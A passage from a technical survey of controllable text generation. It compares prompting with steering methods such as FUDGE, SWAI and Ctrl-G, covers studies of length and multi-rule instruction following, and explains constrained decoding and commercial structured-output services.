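PPLM's topic result is less impressive than it looks because PPLM was tested on only one of the four topics, science and technology, where all the systems scored highest. PPLM has no word lists for world news, sports or business, so Lorandi and Belz ran it only on science and technology, using its lists for science, computers and space. LLaMa2's 55.6% is an average that includes business and world news, which were the hardest topics for most systems. The easier topic probably also raised PPLM's score for both attributes at once. PPLM's input also began with the name of the attribute,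 which may have worked as a small prompt for GPT-2.

This objection does not apply to Prior CTG and GeDi, which covered all four topics and beat LLaMa2 by more than 28 points. Lorandi and Belz's measure of success may explain some of that gap. The topic classifiers were trained on news articles, and a prompted model could bring business into a story about a family without making it resemble business news. ConGenBench used human raters, who might accept such a story as on topic. On sentiment, prompting had no comparable disadvantage and came close to the best systems.

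Every system did much worse when a text had to meet two requirements at once. Prior CTG's texts had the right sentiment 85.5% of the time, the right topic 64.9% of the time, and both 53.9% of the time. Many earlier papers report the average of the two separate scores, which here would have been 75.2%. Multi CTG met both requirements 12.5% of the time, the same rate as random guessing with two sentiments and four topics.

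Prompting was also weak at including required words. Each text had to contain four, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield". LLaMa2 used at least one 89.8% of the time, but all four only 27.6%. C BART, a system fine-tuned to insert and replace words until the required ones are present, included all four every time.

Adding examples to the prompt usually lowered scores. LLaMa2's sentiment score fell from 90.7% to 82.1% with two examples, and its topic and two-attribute scores also fell. Mistral had shown the same pattern on most ConGenBench tasks.

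Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers. Five of theirs were lower, and the largest drop was for DExperts on neutral openings, from 95.4% to 50.5%. With two possible sentiments, a system would score 50% if the requested sentiment had no effect on its text. Zhong and colleagues had measured DExperts at 94.7%, so a fault in Lorandi and Belz's run seems more likely than a weakness in the method. PPLM's score rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.2% on its own openings.

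The comparison does not settle how well prompting works today, mainly because the prompted models, LLaMa2 and Falcon 40B, both date from 2023. Lorandi and Belz searched for steering methods in September of that year. The study is good evidence on how the techniques of 2023 compared with one another, although automatic classifiers did all the judging.

### Keeping a conversation easy for beginners

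Some attributes are hard to maintain by request even in a capable model. A beginner in Japanese may know a few hundred words, and a chatbot that uses many others is little use as a conversation partner. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, tried four ways to keep Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, at the right level:

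- The baseline prompt described the student's level in a few words, such as "absolute beginner".
- The detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample conversation and a list of 100 expressions the student knew.
- Overgeneration had the model write five replies and chose the one with the smallest share of difficult words.
- FUDGE used a classifier that read an unfinished sentence and estimated its level on the scale of Japan's standard proficiency test.

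Their version of FUDGE considers the 50 most likely tokens and takes a weighted average of two sets of logits:

new logits = λ × classifier's logits + (1 − λ) × base model's logits

Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.8 for the human test, which leaves the base model's logits with only a fifth of their weight. A base-model preference of 148 to 1 between two tokens, a logit difference of 5, shrinks to 2.7 to 1, a difference of 1. They suspect, probably rightly, that the limit of 50 tokens prevents this from ruining the text. Fluency fell sharply above λ = 0.9.

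Six university students, most of them beginners, had a six-turn spoken conversation with each version, without knowing which was which. After each turn they read the chatbot's reply, marked the words they did not understand and reported whether they understood the reply as a whole.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
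| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Overgeneration | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

The detailed prompt is the fairer comparison, and FUDGE beat it by 25 percentage points. That is nine replies out of 36, from only six students, so the true size of the advantage is uncertain. The gap was much smaller in a larger automatic test of 75 simulated conversations at all levels of difficulty, where 14.4% of words were above the target level with the detailed prompt and 13.3% with FUDGE.

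Reply length may explain part of FUDGE's success. In the simulated conversations, its replies averaged 76 tokens, compared with 104 for the baseline prompt and 128 for the detailed one. A shorter reply contains less that a beginner might not understand. The user could also ask for short replies in the prompt.

The prompted versions also became harder to understand as the conversation went on, while FUDGE stayed at about the same level. Jin and colleagues call this rise in difficulty "alignment drift", a term from earlier work on Spanish tutoring. FUDGE's classifier scores every token, so it steers the sixth turn as strongly as the first. With prompting, the instruction becomes a smaller part of the context as the conversation grows, and the model's own difficult replies may lead to more of them.

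FUDGE needs logit access, so Jin and colleagues could not run it on GPT-4 Turbo, their other model. With the detailed prompt, 13.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's words were above the target level, close to the figure for Qwen with FUDGE. Jin and colleagues imagine each student having a personal classifier, stored on a phone, that adjusts the logits of a commercial chatbot, but OpenAI's newest models do not return the probabilities this would need.

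### Word statistics against a prompted base model

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gains over prompting. Its two-stage method, SWAI, needs labelled text but no trained classifier.

Before generation, SWAI builds a table that scores each token by how strongly it is associated with the target class of text. If a token makes up a share p of the target texts and a share q of the other texts, its raw score is roughly

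score = log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( q / (1 − q) )

SWAI adds a small amount to each count so that rare tokens do not get extreme scores, then divides each score by its estimated statistical error. In a collection of news articles rewritten for learners, "people" and "very" score highly for the elementary level, and "which" and "rather" for the advanced level.

At each generation step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores in the table. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5.

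Ahmed's attempt to steer with word counts had mostly failed, possibly because the formula used only the target style. SWAI compares the target with other texts, so a word that is common everywhere gets no advantage. Most of SWAI's effect comes from its table of token scores. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, reading-level accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points. When they replaced the table for elementary text with the one for advanced text, accuracy on elementary passages dropped from 91.7% to 9.5%.

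They tested SWAI on rewriting articles at one of three reading levels, on making requests polite, neutral or impolite, and on producing toxic or non-toxic text. GPT-4o judged the results. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the first two tasks, and the published figures for toxicity:

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
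| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

The prompted models were base models without instruction tuning. Their score of 37.1% on three reading levels is barely above random guessing, about what one would expect from models not trained to follow instructions. In this experiment, simple word statistics steered a base model well, and better than GeDi and DExperts did. The experiment did not test SWAI against the kind of prompting that ConGenBench found so effective.

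The toxicity figures need even more care. Prompting scored badly because the model almost never wrote toxic text when asked to, which few users would count as a failure of control. It succeeded in 0.5% of cases, against 38.5% for SWAI. The published precision and recall figures also imply that about half of the prompted texts were supposed to be toxic, compared with about a third of SWAI's. A method that never wrote anything toxic would therefore score about 50% on the prompting set and 65% on the SWAI set.

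The gains in reading level seem to be real. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate texts and 73% of the advanced texts. The steering had to be fairly gentle. Accuracy was 64.7% with a bonus of 1 and peaked with a bonus of 1.5, while larger bonuses favoured typical words that did not fit the sentence.

### Length and exact counts in current models

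The models in these comparisons are now old. Recent studies show how much prompting has improved, but they don't compare it with steered models. None of these studies includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may do better.

Current models keep close to a word limit when it is short. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight models wrote about 28 topics under different limits. With caps of 50 to 200 words, the average length stayed just under the cap. With a cap of 1,000 words, averages ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shorter responses still follow the instruction, which sets only a maximum, but most of the models would have written too little for a user who wanted about 1,000 words.

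Exact counts are still difficult. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5's reasoning switched off. The average over eleven models was as follows:

| Instruction, where N is the number of words | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
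| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

This is clearly better than Mistral-7B-Instruct's 12% for five words in ConGenBench, though the tasks differ. Most failures were also close. With the plain instruction, answers missed the target by an average of 0.71 words, counting exact answers as zero.

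The effect of wording is harder to explain. All four instructions require the same thing, but the last one cut the success rate by 20 points. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the drop, because positive wordings also differed in a further test with nine models. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain version. Changing the wording can also change which model ranks first. FUDGE isn't sensitive to wording, since its discriminator receives a label or a number rather than a sentence, but its accuracy depends on its training data.

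One likely cause of the errors is that models do not accurately track how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B estimate the length of their own text, and their estimation errors grew as the text got longer. The Qwen3 models that estimated length more accurately also tended to control it better. Llama was better at counting words than tokens, and it followed word limits more closely than token limits.

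### Several requirements at once

Real requests often combine a format with a tone, an audience and a length. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user states such requirements at different points and the last reply must meet all of them. Older tests with one or two requirements in a single message are now too easy, since leading models score close to 100%.

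One half of the ComplexIF benchmark has 1,245 tasks, each a conversation of four to ten user turns. Each task sets one to three format rules, such as including a keyword a given number of times, and a program checks whether the model follows them. The benchmark includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts, so none is impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every rule in 48.4% of tasks, while the average across the 14 models tested was 25.1%.

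The other half covers requirements that need judgement, such as a persona or a tone, and a typical task contains about six. Three language models graded the replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The choice of grader changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

In ComplexIF, most models succeeded only about a third as often with three rules as with one. Lengthening the conversation from four turns to ten made no measurable difference, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. This seems to conflict with the drift that Jin and colleagues saw, possibly because the ComplexIF conversations were written in advance, up to the final reply, so a model's own earlier mistakes could not affect its later replies. Format rules may also be easier to keep following than a level of difficulty, which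 affects the choice of every word.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps considerably. It raised the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve rules at a time, using 36 kinds of rule. GPT-5.5 was clearly the best, meeting every rule in 64.2% of all cases, but its success rate fell below half at seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

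Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chances of success multiply. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time will follow seven together about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The success rate for each rule also falls by an average of about 8% of its value per added rule.

Success rates fell most for structural rules, about twice as fast as for rules about particular words. Models almost always avoided a forbidden word, even alongside many other rules. They wrote the right number of sentences every time when that was the only rule, but averaged 54% across all the tests. To meet a sentence count, a model has to keep track of the whole text rather than just avoid one choice. PPLM and FUDGE had the same trouble with structure, for a related reason.

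Vasileva also tried to raise the limit without changing the models. Asking them to plan first did not help. Having a model check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, added only one or two rules to the number it could handle. Taking the best of five is rejection sampling with a program as the discriminator. If the attempts had been independent, the largest gains for the three models Vasileva tested would have been 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24, because a model that failed on a set of rules once was likely to fail on it again.

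## Constrained decoding: fixed rules in place of learned classifiers, up to 2026

Prompted models often miscount words or break a required format, mistakes that a short program can detect. Constrained decoding runs such a program during generation. Before the model generates each token, the program finds the tokens that would make a valid text impossible and sets their logits to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero probability.

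### Masking the tokens that break a rule

Suppose a company sorts customer reviews with software that reads JSON, a common format for exchanging data. The software accepts only two answers, `{"tone": "positive"}` and `{"tone": "negative"}`. The table follows one answer, treating each piece of JSON as a single token:

| Text so far | Tokens the rule allows | Example of a blocked token |
|---|---|---|
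| Nothing | `{` | "Sure" |
| `{` | `"tone":` | `"mood":` |
| `{"tone":` | `"positive"` or `"negative"` | `"mixed"` |
| `{"tone": "positive"` | `}` | A comma, which would start another field |
| `{"tone": "positive"}` | End of text | Any further comment |

If the model gives "mixed" a probability of 60%, "positive" 30% and "negative" 10%, masking removes "mixed" and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. The software can read either remaining answer, but both were less likely than "mixed" before masking.

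The program has to track how far the text has got. For simple rules, it can use a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each token. To check for the phrase "gets cold", the machine needs three states: nothing yet, just read "gets", and phrase complete. JSON objects can be nested to any depth, so checking them requires a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts, and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open. A model's tokens don't always line up with the grammar's symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by precomputing which sequences of symbols the tokens can produce.

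Masking can speed up generation. When the rule allows only one continuation, such as a field name, the software can insert it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed Llama 3.1 8B writing JSON for calling software functions. The median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, a tool that uses this shortcut. The median was 30.3 milliseconds with Outlines, another tool, which also took about 3.5 seconds to prepare each set of rules.

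### A forecast of 0 or 1

FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by a forecast between 0 and 1. Constrained decoding replaces this forecast with a check that returns 1 if the text can still become valid after that token and 0 if it can't. The check needs no trained classifier. It also needs no control-strength setting, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

Constrained decoding works for rules that let a program determine from an unfinished text which tokens may come next, such as those of data formats and poetic metre. The poetry generator *Hafez* built a finite-state machine containing every line with the right stress pattern and a chosen rhyme word, then searched it for a fluent line. A machine like this would block a rhyme word that came too early, whereas FUDGE's discriminators could only make it less likely.

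Masking can also enforce a required word, but often clumsily. Almost any opening can still lead to the word, so the mask blocks nothing until there is only enough room left for the word, then forces it in. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence had to end with "in the park" and the text from Guidance ended "an heavily secured.in the park".

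A program can't determine from the first words of a text whether the finished text will be formal or stay on topic. "Do you wanna" could be a quotation at the start of a formal report, and a text about cooking can switch to outer space in its last sentence. A program can ban "wanna", but a text without that word can still be informal. English sentence structure is also hard to check because English, unlike program code, has no exact grammar for a program to apply.

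Where masking applies, it guarantees that every finished text obeys the rule, whereas FUDGE only makes this more likely. But masking doesn't guarantee that the text will finish, since a model can keep writing inside a text field until it reaches its token limit. It also doesn't guarantee that the content is right, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures the accuracy of the values separately from compliance with the format.

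### How masking distorts the probabilities

A mask treats a token that nearly always leads to a valid text the same as one that almost never does. Suppose that the model can begin with either of two tokens:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a valid text if the model continues without a mask | 1% | 100% |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| Correct share of valid texts | 8% | 92% |
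| Share with masking | 90% | 10% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask blocks neither, and A keeps its 90% probability. Later masks then force the texts that began with A into the few valid endings, however low a probability the model assigns them. Rejection sampling would give the correct proportions but would need about nine drafts for each valid text.

*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the relative probabilities of any two valid texts the same as in the base model. In this example, valid texts that begin with A should be about an eleventh as common as those that begin with B, but masking makes them nine times as common.

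*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B. Asked for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without constraints. The share ending in 1 fell to 30% under a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0, the mask allowed only 00000.

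*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar with a model that assigns the same probability to all 17 strings. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

### Learning the missing forecast from earlier texts

To correct this distortion, a method has to estimate how likely the unsteered model is to finish with a valid text after each token. This is FUDGE's forecast, with validity as the attribute. Park and colleagues developed a method called ASAp that learns it from the texts it generates:

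1. ASAp generates a text with ordinary masking, using a forecast of 1 for every allowed token.
2. At each step, it records how much probability the mask removed.
3. It works backwards through the text and updates the forecast c for each prefix: c(prefix) = Σ p(w | prefix) × c(prefix + w).
4. It uses the new forecasts to generate the next text, then repeats the process.

The formula averages the forecasts for all possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model has a 1 in 100 million chance of stopping after 00000. Once ASAp has generated that string, its forecast for an opening 0 drops from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion, so the string almost never appears again.

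Park and colleagues proved that the forecasts converge to the correct values, but this can take a long time because ASAp learns about a path only by generating a text that follows it. Most grammars allow far more paths than this one.

The tests of ASAp used Mistral-7B on 30 small programming tasks and six sentence-parsing tasks, with 2,000 texts generated for each task. On the programming tasks, ASAp came closer than masking to the correct distribution, with roughly half the total squared error. On the parsing tasks, its error was slightly higher than masking's, though six tasks are too few to show much.

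ASAp's effect on correctness was mixed. On one task, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times out of 2,000, and masking did so 12 times. On another, masking succeeded 363 times and ASAp 69 times. ASAp had converged slowly on the second task, but even a perfect correction only restores the model's relative probabilities for valid programs. The correction helps most when the model already tends to give correct programs higher probability.

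Generating hundreds of texts to improve one answer is impractical for most users. After an error, masking replaces only the last token, while ASAp starts the text again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise by going back a variable distance. Sequential Monte Carlo, which runs several copies of a text at once, can also reduce the distortion. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for good complete texts, which changes its weights.

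### Ctrl-G: calculating the forecast with a simpler model

Zhang and colleagues avoid this trial and error with Ctrl-G, which calculates the forecast from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state. Earlier tokens have no further influence, so Ctrl-G can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations without listing them.

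Ctrl-G combines the HMM with a finite-state machine for the rule and works backwards from the end of the text. Let V be the chance of meeting the rule when the HMM is in hidden state z, the machine is in state s and n tokens remain:

V(z, s, n) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(w | z′) × V(z′, s′, n − 1)

The sum covers every next hidden state z′ and every next token w, and s′ is the machine's state after reading w. When no tokens remain, V is 1 if the text meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

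Take the phrase "gets cold" and an HMM with only one hidden state, which always gives "gets" a probability of 10% and "cold" 20%. The chances of completing the phrase are:

| Tokens left | Nothing yet | Just wrote "gets" | Phrase complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 22% | 100% |
| 3 | 4% | 23.6% | 100% |

If the phrase hasn't started and three tokens remain, the chance of success is 22% after "gets" and 2% after any other token. Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probabilities by these forecasts, which raises the odds of "gets" relative to the other tokens by a factor of eleven. With two tokens left, every token except "gets" has a forecast of zero, so Ctrl-G blocks all the others.

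The text therefore always meets the rule, and a poor match between the HMM and the language model affects only how natural the text is. For the sentence that had to end "in the park", Ctrl-G generated "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

The HMMs in the experiments had 32,768 hidden states. Training an HMM requires many texts generated by the language model, but the same HMM then works with any rule that a finite-state machine can express. FUDGE, by contrast, needs a new classifier for each new kind of attribute. The extra computation per token grows with the size of the finite-state machine and with the square of the number of hidden states.

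Zhang and colleagues first tested Ctrl-G by having GPT-2 Large write sentences that contained three to five everyday concepts.

| Method | Sentences with every concept | BLEU (overlap with human-written sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 31.5 |

The base models for FUDGE and NeuroLogic had trained on examples of this task, while Ctrl-G's had not.

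The second test compared GPT-4 with Ctrl-G running on a seven-billion-parameter model. Both had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, and most of the tasks required certain phrases, a length of up to 32 words, or both. Each system generated 128 versions and returned the one with the highest probability under its language model. Human raters scored the quality from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements.

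| | GPT-4, continuing | Ctrl-G, continuing | GPT-4, filling a gap | Ctrl-G, filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.40 | 4.08 | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Met the requirements | 57% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Met them with quality above 3 | 56% | 92% | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often broke the rules. Newer models follow instructions better, though the exact word counts in the previous section suggest that they would still make mistakes on tasks like these.

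Formal rules can sometimes influence qualities that are harder to define formally, such as reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 293 school mathematics problems where the model had left some of the given numbers out of its reasoning. Steering the model towards using all the numbers raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to guide the reasoning that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

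### Do required formats make answers worse?

Most people use constrained decoding to get JSON or another data format, so it matters whether the format makes the content worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found large drops in performance on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in ordinary text, 74.7% when asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields.

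The order of the fields explains some of the results. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON, it always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without reasoning first. On classification tasks, restricting the output often helped, probably by ruling out answers that weren't among the options.

Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison used different prompts for text and JSON. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or the required fields. With better-matched prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constraints than without on three tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The gap on the second task is about six questions out of 150. Kurt works for .txt, a company that promotes structured generation, but the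 criticism of the prompts is sound. Geng, Cooper and colleagues also found that constraints improved results, by up to 4%.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. These are the averages:

| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
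|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for it and a mask enforces it | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for the format caused most of the loss, and the mask added only 1.6 points. This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. When the prompt specifies the format, the model already gives most of its probability to valid tokens, so the mask removes less. When Lee and colleagues applied a mask without mentioning the format in the prompt, the output was incoherent.

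Having the model answer in ordinary text and reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Letting the model reason privately before answering also helped, but it worsened results more often than the two-step method did.

The newer commercial models in the study mostly avoided the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than with ordinary text. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on JSON.

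Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. The losses probably differ because Lee and colleagues used simple formats, while Fan's prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach, and every step with a check. Many of Haiku's answers ran out of tokens. With a prompt that asked for the same content in prose, accuracy was 80.7%.

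Running out of tokens doesn't explain every loss. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and the gap remained when Fan allowed four times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing on the same problems. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan concludes that formatting lowers accuracy when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. Here too, reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered most of the losses.

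### Structured output as a commercial service

Constrained decoding needs access to logits, so users could not apply it to services such as OpenAI's, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes. Providers have since started to run it on their own servers, usually under the name "structured output". The user sends a description of the format and the provider does the masking, so the user can control which tokens are possible without seeing the logits.

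OpenAI already offered constrained decoding for GPT-4o mini in 2024, when Tam and colleagues tested it. In early 2026, Lee and colleagues could enforce XML, Markdown and LaTeX through OpenAI's service, but only JSON through Anthropic's and xAI's (xAI develops Grok).

Anthropic launched its version of constrained decoding as a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. By late October 2026, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* listed it as generally available for 17 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Google Cloud also offers it for some Claude models.

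The user describes the required fields in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of data. Anthropic's system converts the description into a grammar and stores it for 24 hours after its last use, so later requests start faster. It also adds an explanation of the format to the prompt. The grammar applies only to the final output, so the model can reason freely beforehand, much as Lee and colleagues recommend.

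The service supports only part of JSON Schema. Users can list the permitted values of a field or require it to match a simple pattern, such as a date. They can't set a minimum or maximum for a number, limit the length of text, or define structures that contain themselves. A request can include at most 24 optional fields, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar.

Anthropic also lists cases where the output may not match the requested format. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons or reach its token limit. It may also capitalise a permitted value differently from the user's list.

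The service puts required fields before optional ones, so if the answer is required and the explanation is optional, the model writes the answer first, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Making both fields required keeps them in the user's order. However, Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

These services don't let users run FUDGE or DExperts. JSON Schema can rule values out but can't make a permitted word more or less likely. A user who wants a formal reply in JSON can enforce the JSON but must ask for formality in the prompt.
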